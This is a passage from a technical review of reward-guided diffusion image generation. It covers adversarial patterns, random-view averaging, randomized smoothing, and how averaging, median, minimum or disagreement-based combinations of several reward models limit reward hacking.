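The dog-to-cat run also used BigGAN rather than a diffusion model. Because BigGAN generated every picture, the optimizer could not change the pixels directly, but the gradient from plain CLIP still led it in a misleading direction. This is evidence against relying on a fixed generator alone. However, a GAN generates an image in one pass, with no later denoising steps that could remove a faint pattern, so a diffusion model might have done better.

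Some measured evidence comes from a benchmark of 30,000 photo captions, for which a model had to pick each picture's caption from 100 candidates:

| Pictures | Correct captions according to CLIP | Correct captions according to a held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, an earlier method with CLIP and BigGAN | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

The held-out model was trained separately and not used in the optimization. BigSleep's pictures scored higher than real photographs on CLIP but far lower on the held-out model, as we would expect if much of their CLIP score came from quirks of CLIP. FuseDream nearly closed the gap on the held-out model, but it also used better starting points and a different latent search method, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the views. The 98.5 percent is also suspicious, because FuseDream's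 pictures are unlikely to match their captions better than real photographs do.

### Patterns that survive random views

Averaging over random views lowers a pattern's reward only if the pattern fails in many of them. An optimizer that takes the random views into account can search for patterns that work in most of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that such patterns are easy to find for an image classifier. Its method, Expectation Over Transformation, maximizes the average log-probability of a wrong class over randomly transformed copies of an image, with a penalty on visible change. Apart from the penalty, this objective is the view-averaged reward, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward.

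"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" assigned a random wrong class to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then optimized each image so that a classifier would choose that class under random transformations. The transformations rescaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. In 1,000 new random views of each optimized image, the classifier chose the assigned class 96.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.01 percent for the original photographs. In a physical test, a 3D-printed turtle with an optimized surface pattern was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles.

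So a small pattern can raise a classifier's score in most views at once. But Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, a pattern that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that must also survive shifts and rescaling. In guidance, this may be enough if a meaningful change becomes an easier way to raise the score than an adversarial pattern.

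A transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value would remove all adversarial patterns, but it would also destroy the picture. Some patterns can survive any view that keeps the content recognizable, and the method does not restrict what happens in views outside the chosen range.

Errors that survive averaging can be plainly visible. Using 16 noisy crops, Augustin and colleagues produced a picture of the words "space bar" in front of a starry background, which CLIP classified as the keyboard key. Most crops of such a picture still contain lettering and stars, so averaging over them cannot correct the mistake.

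### When random transformations served as a defense

Security researchers have tested the same idea on classifiers, where random transformations have a poor record as a defense. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random selection of image changes in random order before classification. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the changes as coming from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and color changes. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defenses.

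Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this figure was due in large part to a weak test. Some of BaRT's transformations block gradients, so the original evaluation replaced the transformations with small neural networks that imitate them. These networks imitated some transformations badly. They could not imitate a crop at all, because a crop can move pixels a long way and each of the networks' output pixels depended only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away.

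Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. BaRT classified 88 percent of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52 percent under the original style of attack, and to 25 percent when the attack used exact gradients wherever they exist.

They then built the strongest defense they could from differentiable transformations and tuned its settings automatically. It averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies, much as guidance averages rewards over views. Under the standard attack, which follows the average gradient over views, the classifier's accuracy was 71 percent. An improved attack reduced it to 6 percent. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, the accuracies were 34 and 30 percent, so the defense still helped somewhat there. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial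 Samples* (2018) had already found that attacks adapted to the defense defeated three randomized methods, including random cropping with rescaling.

The gap between 71 and 6 percent arose mainly because the standard attack's gradients were too noisy for it to find the surviving patterns. Among the attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues compared, those with less random variation in their gradients did more damage. Even the best attack needed more than 1,000 iterations before the accuracy leveled off. A guided run usually has a few dozen steps, so it may end before it finds a pattern that works in most views. Noise optimization and fine-tuning can take far more steps, so they offer less of this protection.

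Extra views therefore steady the gradient, which helps the optimizer find real improvements but also any weaknesses that remain in the averaged score. Momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into later steps, has the same effect, and Wallace and colleagues combined it with crops in DOODL. Using only a few views doesn't solve the problem, because a noisier gradient slows real improvements too.

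These attacks also differ from guidance in that an attacker must keep the change small and wants the classifier to be wrong, while guidance has no such limit and can raise the score by improving the picture. The diffusion model also removes some patterns as it denoises. The 6 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often views fail in guidance, but the result does show that averaging over random transformations alone doesn't make a score safe to optimize.

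Randomness may matter less than averaging. In the linear example, averaging over seven fixed shifts removed most of the fine pattern. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that defenses often keep their robustness without randomness, and that randomness can even help an attacker who tries repeatedly. Repeated tries are less of a concern in guidance because it follows the average score, so a high score on one random draw has no lasting effect. Drawing new views at each step is still useful because it keeps the image from adapting to one fixed set of crops.

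### What randomized smoothing certifies

For Gaussian noise there is a mathematical guarantee, though it covers much less than guidance would need. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a smoothed one. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often when the image receives random Gaussian noise. Suppose the top class comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

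$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.98$ and $p_B = 0.02$, the radius is about 0.51, so no change shorter than that can alter the answer, even if it is chosen adversarially.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent and was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images. At a radius of 3, the best certified figure was 12 percent, and the noise this required reduced ordinary accuracy to 44 percent. A radius of 0.5 is small, because it allows a change of half the brightness range in a single input value, or a third of one brightness level in all 150,528.

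In the proof, the worst case among all classifiers with the given probabilities is a linear one, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. The noise calculation showed the same limit of smoothing for a linear reward.

A reward model outputs a score rather than a class, but a related theorem, which Cohen and colleagues cite from later work, covers scores between 0 and 1. If $\hat{h}$ is the average of such a score over Gaussian noise, then for any two images $x$ and $x'$

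$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\hat{h}(x')) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat{h}(x))\big| \le \frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

Rescaling a bounded reward to this range would make the theorem apply to views that differ only in their noise. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and a starting score of 0.5, a change of length 0.05, or about a thirtieth of a brightness level per input, can raise the averaged score to at most 0.84. For a change of one full level per input, the bound is too close to 1 to be useful.

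The bound weakens further over a guided run because the distances covered in successive steps can add up. For example, 50 steps of length 0.05 may move the image by 2.5 units, or 50 times the noise level. Steps of that length would be very gentle for guidance, which aims to change what the picture shows. The gradient also acts on the noisy image $x_t$, and the diffusion network may turn a small change there into a larger one in the clean-image estimate.

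Even a bound that held over the whole run would not solve the problem, because the theorem limits a score increase from a better picture exactly as much as one from an adversarial pattern. A certificate is useful for a classifier because the right answer should stay the same when the image changes imperceptibly, but in guidance the score is supposed to rise. The theorem also assumes the exact average over the noise, or an estimate with known error, whereas guidance uses only a few views. It does not cover crops or shifts.

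Randomized smoothing can still inspire useful methods without its guarantee. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) cites it as an inspiration for a fine-tuning method, but that method optimizes an approximation of the worst score near each image instead of the average. The paper mentions Gaussian averaging only as a possible alternative.

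## What is gained by averaging gradients over several reward models?

Random views cannot correct a mistake that a reward model makes in every view, as CLIP did when it mistook the words "space bar" for the key. A second reward model with different training may score such a picture correctly. Averaging their gradients halves the effect of a pattern that raises only one model's score, while an improvement that raises both scores keeps its full effect.

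### The weighted sum and its gradient

A reward ensemble of $M$ models usually combines their scores in a weighted sum,

$$R(x, c) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i\, r_i(x, c),$$

with positive weights $\lambda_i$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the guidance gradient is

$$g_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r_i(\hat{x}_0, c).$$

Averaging the scores is therefore equivalent to averaging the raw gradients. In practice, the program adds up the scores and backpropagates once. The method also combines easily with random views, since every model can score every view.

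The weights have to compensate for the reward models' different scales. According to Eyring and colleagues, most images score between 20 and 30 on PickScore, −2 and 2 on ImageReward, and 0.2 and 0.4 on HPSv2, while CLIPScore runs from 0 to 1. In an unweighted sum, a change spanning the typical PickScore range would count 50 times as much as one spanning the typical HPSv2 range, and the ensemble would behave much like PickScore alone.

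Only the width of a reward's range matters here, because a constant offset disappears from the gradient. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), a fine-tuning method, divides PickScore by 26 to bring it to a scale of 0 to 1, then weights it equally with CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. PickScores between 20 and 30 become values between 0.77 and 1.15, a range of width 0.38. If HPSv2.1 scores for the images in question range from 0.2 to 0.4, PickScore still counts about twice as much as HPSv2.1.

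Finding good weights for several reward models by trial and error can take a long search. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) steers sampling with two reward models, keeping the first weight at 1 and trying 21 values from 2 to 1,000 for the second.

### Averaging unit-length gradients

Score ranges are also a rough guide at best, because a score with a narrow range can still have a steep slope at a particular image. An alternative is to scale each gradient to length 1 before averaging:

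$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\, r_i(\hat{x}_0, c).$$

Suppose two gradients are at right angles, one of length 10 and the other of length 1. Their average points within 6 degrees of the longer one. If both are first scaled to unit length, the average points halfway between them.

*Diffusion Blend* (2025) normalizes gradients in this way when it guides sampling with two rewards, so that neither dominates merely because of its scale. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared both versions in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, while fine-tuning a generator that needs only a few steps. All the rewards rose with unit-length gradients, whereas the CLIP score never reached a high level with a plain weighted sum.

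However, when a model's score is already close to its peak, its gradient is short, and normalizing it also scales up any error it contains. Normalization also changes the effective weights at every step, so the sampler no longer follows the gradient of one fixed score.

The length of the combined gradient now depends on how well the models agree. If every pair of unit-length gradients has cosine similarity $\kappa$, their average has length $\sqrt{\kappa + (1-\kappa)/M}$. Four gradients at right angles to each other give a step half as long as four identical ones, so guidance becomes weaker where the models disagree, unless the sampler rescales the result. (Other combination rules, such as following the lowest score, respond to disagreement more directly.)

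Fine-tuning offers another option because it can generate several images for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes Multi-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, subtracting its mean over the group of images and dividing by its standard deviation, before forming the weighted sum. Guidance for a single image has no group from which to compute the mean and standard deviation.

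### How much error averaging removes

Consider one entry of the normalized gradients, for example the red value of one pixel. Assume that model $i$ gives $g_i = s + e_i$, where $s$ is a signal common to all models and $e_i$ is that model's error. Over many pixels and images, let the errors have mean zero and variance $v$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The variance of the average error contains $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms:

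$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i\Big) = \frac{M v + M(M-1)\,\rho v}{M^2} = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

The table gives the remaining error variance as a multiple of $v$:

| Number of models | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
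| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Averaging the gradients of four reward models reduces the error variance from $v$ to $0.25v$ if their errors are independent, but only to $0.70v$ if the errors have a pairwise correlation $\rho$ of 0.6. Adding more models cannot reduce the variance below $\rho v$, so at that correlation even an unlimited ensemble leaves more variance ($0.6v$) than two models with independent errors ($0.5v$).

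Luo and colleagues explicitly make the optimistic assumption that the good features of an image are common to all reward models, while the artifacts are random and specific to each. This amounts to assuming that $\rho$ is near zero. This assumption seems doubtful for PickScore and HPSv2, which started from the same CLIP network.

The formula also assumes that all models are equally accurate. Suppose a second model's errors are independent of the first's but have four times the variance. The plain average has an error variance of $1.25v$, so adding the second model makes the gradient worse. Weighting the better model four times as heavily would reduce the variance to $0.8v$, but this requires knowing how large each model's errors are.

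Reward models don't always share a common signal. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches the prompt, while the LAION aesthetic score ignores the prompt. An ensemble of the two balances prompt match against aesthetic quality, which may be what the user wants, but it doesn't measure either more precisely.

There is a more serious problem. The formula gives the size of the remaining error, but an optimizer does not run into that error at random. It seeks it out. A small random change to an image is as likely to lose score from the error as to gain from it. Guidance moves the image along $s + \bar{e}$, where $s$ and $\bar{e}$ now stand for the whole signal and the whole average error. If these are unrelated, a small step of size $\eta$ raises the combined score by about

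$$\eta\,\big(\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{e}\rVert^2\big),$$

and the second term is never negative. Say that for a single model $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is four times $\lVert s\rVert^2$. (The ratio is illustrative.) Then 80 percent of the increase in score is spurious. Averaging over four models reduces this share to 50 percent with independent errors, but only to 74 percent at a correlation of 0.6.

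Repeated steps probably make this worse, since they move the image toward regions where all the models overrate it. A correlation measured on ordinary images is weak evidence of the correlation in those regions. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning with several rewards made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over after long enough training, so it recommends stopping early. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that ensembles help only partially, because artifacts appear under many reward models.

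### ReNO's ensemble and its other restraints

The appendix to ReNO compares all 15 combinations of four reward models. Its results come from noise optimization with a one-step generator, not from guidance during sampling.

In its full version, ReNO follows the gradient of a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore. After 50 steps, it returns the image with the highest combined score from the run. Eyring and colleagues set the weights to 1 for ImageReward, 5 for HPSv2, 0.05 for PickScore and 1 for CLIPScore. Multiplying each weight by the width of that model's score range gives 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, so ImageReward makes up about 60 percent of the total. Its real share may be larger, because CLIPScore ranges from 0 to 1 but its averages in their tests all stayed below 0.5.

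ReNO also restrains the optimizer in other ways. It adds a regularization term with a weight of 0.01,

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the starting noise and $d$ is the number of values in it. Apart from a constant, this is the log-likelihood of the length of a Gaussian noise vector, and it is highest at a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$. For SD-Turbo, which uses 16,384 noise values for a 512-pixel image, that length is 128.

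The program also clips any gradient longer than 0.1 to that length. With a learning rate of 5 and momentum that carries over 90 percent of the previous update, no single update can move the noise by more than 5 units, or about 4 percent of its typical length. Eyring and colleagues deliberately limit the optimization to 50 steps because they do not want to reach the true optimum, which could be an adversarial image.

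The regularization term controls only the length of the noise vector, not its direction. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that staying close to the original noise isn't enough, because tiny changes to the noise can produce a very different image. Their method instead penalizes drift in the distribution of generated images. In a user study with SDXL-Turbo, another one-step generator, people preferred its images to ReNO's in 63 percent of comparisons. Both methods optimized only HPSv2 in that study, so the comparison tested ReNO's restraints without its ensemble.

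### Which reward models produced the gain

Eyring and colleagues measured attribute binding, which means giving the right color, shape or texture to the right object, on the benchmark T2I-CompBench. They also report the LAION aesthetic score, which ReNO did not optimize. These are the results for SD-Turbo:

| Optimized rewards | Color | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
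| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
| All except ImageReward | 0.689 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 5.733 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

Most of the improvement in binding came from ImageReward, which alone achieved 95 percent of the full ensemble's color gain. The other three models together achieved 59 percent. ImageReward and HPSv2 together achieved 99 percent of the full ensemble's gain averaged over color, shape and texture.

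The other models mattered more for appearance. ImageReward alone lowered the aesthetic score slightly, from 5.647 to 5.611, while the full ensemble raised it to 5.704. HPSv2 or PickScore alone raised it more than the ensemble did. This looks more like combining models with different strengths, some better at judging content and others appearance, than like averaging four noisy measurements to cancel their errors.

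ImageReward's lead may also be partly an artifact of the test. T2I-CompBench checks attribute binding by having a version of BLIP answer questions about the picture, and ImageReward uses BLIP as its backbone, so both could miss the same mistakes. GenEval avoids this overlap by relying on an object detector. The full ensemble raised SD-Turbo's average GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62, but Eyring and colleagues don't report GenEval results for single reward models.

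A smaller test, with 50 prompts for each of the three attributes, suggests that optimizing a single score can waste effort. Optimizing only CLIPScore raised it from 0.362 to 0.483 and improved color binding by 9.7 percentage points. Optimizing all four rewards raised CLIPScore only to 0.437 but improved color binding by 21.7 points. Part of the extra CLIPScore in the first run therefore probably had little to do with better pictures, although ImageReward's contribution explains much of the difference in binding.

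Eyring and colleagues also held out each reward model in turn. On SD-Turbo, optimizing the other three raised ImageReward for 90 percent of images, PickScore for 91 percent, HPSv2 for 95 percent and CLIPScore for 80 percent. ImageReward is the most informative of these checks because the other three all use a CLIP network of the same size, ViT-H/14. Its increase is good evidence that ReNO's gains don't come only from quirks of the CLIP-based scores. But there are no matching figures for single-reward runs, so the improvement could have been almost as general without an ensemble.

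Human ratings support the method as a whole. In a user study with about 1,000 prompts, people preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77 percent of comparisons. They also preferred it in more than 60 percent of comparisons with SDXL, a larger model running 50 denoising steps. All of the ReNO images were made with the full ensemble, noise regularization, clipping and the step limit, so the study doesn't show how much the ensemble alone protects against reward hacking. To measure that, people would have to rate images optimized with one and with four reward models under otherwise equal conditions, preferably in runs long enough for a single reward to cause visible damage.

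### One reward model against several in later work

Some later work varies the number of reward models, but in search or fine-tuning rather than gradient guidance, and it mostly uses other models instead of people to judge the results.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) generates many images with FLUX.1-dev from different starting noises and keeps the best, as measured by the aesthetic score, CLIPScore, ImageReward or an ensemble of all three. Because the three models score on different scales, the ensemble ranks the images under each model and averages the ranks.

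ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories of T2I-CompBench. For color, ImageReward scored 0.830 and the ensemble 0.820, compared with 0.769 without search. The paper attributes this to the aesthetic score, which lowered the color result to 0.762 when used alone. This matches the calculation for models of unequal accuracy, in which a poor member makes the average worse than the best model. The overlap with BLIP can't fully explain the result, since ImageReward also led in the spatial relations category, which uses an object detector.

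The ensemble did better on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Searching by the aesthetic score alone lowered CLIPScore by about 2 percent, and searching by CLIPScore alone lowered the aesthetic score by a similar amount. The ensemble avoided the losses caused by these weaker members. Both it and ImageReward alone improved every measure, including the ratings of a language model not used in the search.

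*TTS-VAR* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an autoregressive model, which builds an image part by part instead of removing noise. Selecting between two candidates by ImageReward raised the GenEval score from 0.709 to 0.740, while selecting by the average of ImageReward and HPSv2 raised it only to 0.724. With four candidates, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.744 and 0.741. Neither of these experiments uses gradients. Choosing among ordinary samples gives adversarial patterns little chance to arise, so an ensemble has less to protect against than in guidance.

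The clearest benefit appears in fine-tuning. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains SD-Turbo on comparisons between its own images, with the reward models deciding which image is better. HPSv2 and ImageReward are held-out rewards in every run listed here:

| Rewards used in training | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.88 | 26.47 | 35.80 | 5.75 |
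| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 35.24 | 10.09 |
| CLIP score | 21.04 | 28.62 | 36.82 | 3.31 |
| PickScore and CLIP score | 23.01 | 28.60 | 37.36 | 10.08 |
| PickScore, CLIP score and aesthetic score | 22.94 | 27.18 | 35.08 | 10.70 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered HPSv2, and training on the CLIP score alone lowered ImageReward. Training on both raised the two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and kept nearly all of the CLIP gain and about three quarters of the PickScore gain. Adding the aesthetic score as a third reward lowered HPSv2 below its starting value, though ImageReward rose a little further.

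Adding a reward model to the ensemble can also introduce new errors. According to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), adding a reward for faithfulness to the prompt helps an image model include the requested elements, but may also lead it to clutter the picture with extra objects that make those elements easier to recognize.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) trains a network to correct the starting noise in a single pass. Kim, Kim and Ye test one reward on SDXL-Turbo and a combination of rewards on a different generator, SANA-Sprint, so we can't separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the generator.

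Luo and colleagues come closest to testing the ensemble without other protection. They weakened their regularization and fine-tuned on HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the CLIP score, first separately and then together. Each reward alone gave poor images, but the combination gave images of reasonable quality. When they removed the penalty that keeps the generator's weights close to their original values, training on several rewards could also easily produce bad images. They support both findings with sample images but no ratings.

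## Can disagreement between reward models be used instead of a plain average?

If an adversarial pattern raises the score from only one of three reward models, a plain average still rises by a third of that increase. Other ways of combining the scores give less weight to a high score that comes from only one model.

### Median, minimum and a penalty on spread

Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be the scores of the clean-image estimate, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2}$. Three rules can replace the mean:

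- **Median.** With an odd number of models, the sampler follows only the gradient of the model with the middle score. With an even number, it averages the gradients of the two middle models.
- **Minimum.** The sampler follows only the gradient of the model with the lowest score.
- **Mean minus $k$ standard deviations.** The sampler combines all the gradients, but with unequal weights.

To find these weights, differentiate $\mu - k\sigma$ with respect to one score $r_m$. The mean changes at the rate $1/M$. For the standard deviation, the chain rule gives

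$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial r_m} = \frac{1}{2\sigma}\cdot\frac{2\,(r_m-\mu)}{M} = \frac{r_m-\mu}{M\sigma},$$

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the shift in $\mu$ itself has no effect. Model $m$ therefore has the weight

$$w_m = \frac{1}{M}\left(1 - k\,\frac{r_m-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose three models give an image the normalized scores 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2:

| Rule | Combined score | Weight of the model at 2.0 | Weight of the model at 0.2 | Weight of the model at −0.2 |
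|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Normalization matters more when taking the minimum score than in a weighted sum, because a constant offset can change which score is lowest. Without normalization, PickScore would never be the minimum in an ensemble with HPSv2, whose scores are far lower.

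Subtracting each model's average score over ordinary images removes most but not all of this problem, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows these differences using 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Comparing an image with unguided images for the same prompt would be more accurate but would take more computation.

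The model with the lowest score can also change abruptly between steps. Suppose model A scores 0.00 and model B scores 0.05, and a step along either model's gradient raises its own score by 0.10 and lowers the other's by 0.08. The first step follows A, which brings A to 0.10 and B to −0.03. B is now lowest, so the next step follows B, which brings A to 0.02 and B to 0.07. These two large steps in nearly opposite directions raise both scores by only 0.02. Two steps along the average gradient would have achieved the same gain without changing direction.

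Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warns of such oscillation and compares the minimum with the mean. The experiments apply gradient ascent to designs such as DNA sequences and robot bodies, not to images or diffusion models, and use six networks trained on different parts of the same data. The minimum beat the mean on four of five tasks when judged by the best of 128 designs, but on only two when judged by the middle-ranked design. Many of the differences are small, and Kolli gives no error ranges.

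### When a lone high score deserves suspicion

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for penalizing uncertainty. If a learned reward $\hat{r}$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $g$ on every image, then the true reward is always at least as high as the penalized reward $\hat{r} - g$. For neural networks, the paper suggests training several reward models on random resamples of the data and using their lowest score as the penalized reward.

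They also explain why a penalty for straying from the original diffusion model can't replace this one. An image may be likely under the diffusion model even if the reward model's training data contained few images like it.

The guarantee carries over to $\mu - k\sigma$ only if the error of the mean never exceeds $k\sigma$. Nothing ensures this for published reward models. Their disagreement can also reflect different goals, such as prompt match and aesthetic quality, rather than error.

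Reward scores sometimes diverge during reward hacking. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on CLIP similarity alone. After 400 steps, CLIP similarity had risen 7.3 percent, while two scores meant to predict human preference, HPS and HP, had fallen 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Both had fallen by less than 0.1 percent at step 200, so the warning came late. Another text-matching score, ICT, rose 6.2 percent along with CLIP, so an ensemble of only CLIP and ICT would have given no warning. It is unclear from these figures whether the model was hacking CLIP or matching prompts better at the expense of appearance.

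In the three-model example, the weight of −0.13 pushes against the gradient of the highest-scoring model. This is useful if its score of 2.0 comes from an adversarial pattern or a garish style, but the other gradients may still raise that score. If all three gradients have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity $\kappa$, a small step changes the highest score in proportion to $-0.13 + 1.13\kappa$, so the score falls only when $\kappa$ is below about 0.12.

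But the highest scorer may be the only model that responds to a real improvement. In ReNO, most of the improvement in object colors came from ImageReward. If a guided step corrects the colors of two objects and only ImageReward's score rises, the median and the minimum may not change, and the penalty on spread may lower the combined score. The scores alone can't distinguish this case from an adversarial pattern. Knowing how accurately each model predicts human preferences would help, since accuracy varies widely. On two preference datasets, Ba and colleagues measured 60.3 percent for CLIP and 88.5 percent for HP.

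Negative weights also create a new weakness, because an almost invisible pattern can lower a score as easily as it can raise one. Lowering the highest score in the example by 0.1 raises $\mu - \sigma$ by about 0.013, although the picture is no better. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this. Choosing $k$ no larger than $1/\sqrt{M-1}$ also prevents it, because no score can lie more than $\sqrt{M-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 0.71 for three models and 0.58 for four. With two models and $k = 1$, the rule is the same as taking the minimum.

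The weights also don't depend on the size of the disagreement. Scores of 0.02, 0.002 and −0.002 give the same weights as 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2, and the formula divides by zero when the scores are identical. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, instead subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean. The weights then become $\frac{1}{M}\big(1 - 2\lambda(r_m - \mu)\big)$ and approach equality as the scores get closer together.

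### GARDO penalizes only the most suspicious images

Disagreement can also determine which images need protection, without changing the reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of 24 images for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely without passing a reward gradient back to the pixels.

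Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. The penalty limits reward hacking but slows learning, so He and colleagues apply it only to images with a suspiciously high reward. They optimize a single reward, either the GenEval score for composition or the accuracy of text in the image. Two other models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score, serve only as checks. For each image $x$, the method computes

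$$U(x) = w_{\text{opt}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{IR}}(x) + w_{\text{aes}}(x)\big),$$

where each $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ beats under the optimized reward, ImageReward or the aesthetic score. An image that beats 90 percent of the others under the optimized reward, but only 30 and 20 percent under the two checks, gets $U = 0.65$. Unlike a standard deviation, $U$ is high only when the optimized reward ranks an image above the checks.

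At first, the 10 percent of images with the highest $U$ receive the penalty. This share grows by a tenth when average disagreement rises above its highest value in the last 20 epochs and shrinks by a tenth when average disagreement falls below its lowest. The reference model starts as the original generator, but GARDO replaces it with the current generator at least every 100 updates, so the penalty mostly discourages moving away from a recent version. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group.

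The results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval were:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 |

PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) are held-out rewards here. He and colleagues also list ImageReward and the aesthetic score among their unseen measures, but both influence which images the method penalizes.

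GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's, and the ordinary KL penalty preserved HPSv3 better but slowed learning. With DiffusionNFT as the training algorithm, GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 with a KL penalty on all images.

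These results don't show how much the disagreement measure contributes. Even the version without the diversity credit both penalizes images selectively and regularly replaces the reference model, and He and colleagues report no run that penalizes a random tenth of the images. They do show examples of images with high $U$ that score well on the optimized reward and very poorly on the held-out ones. They evaluate the method with automatic scores and sample images, not human ratings.

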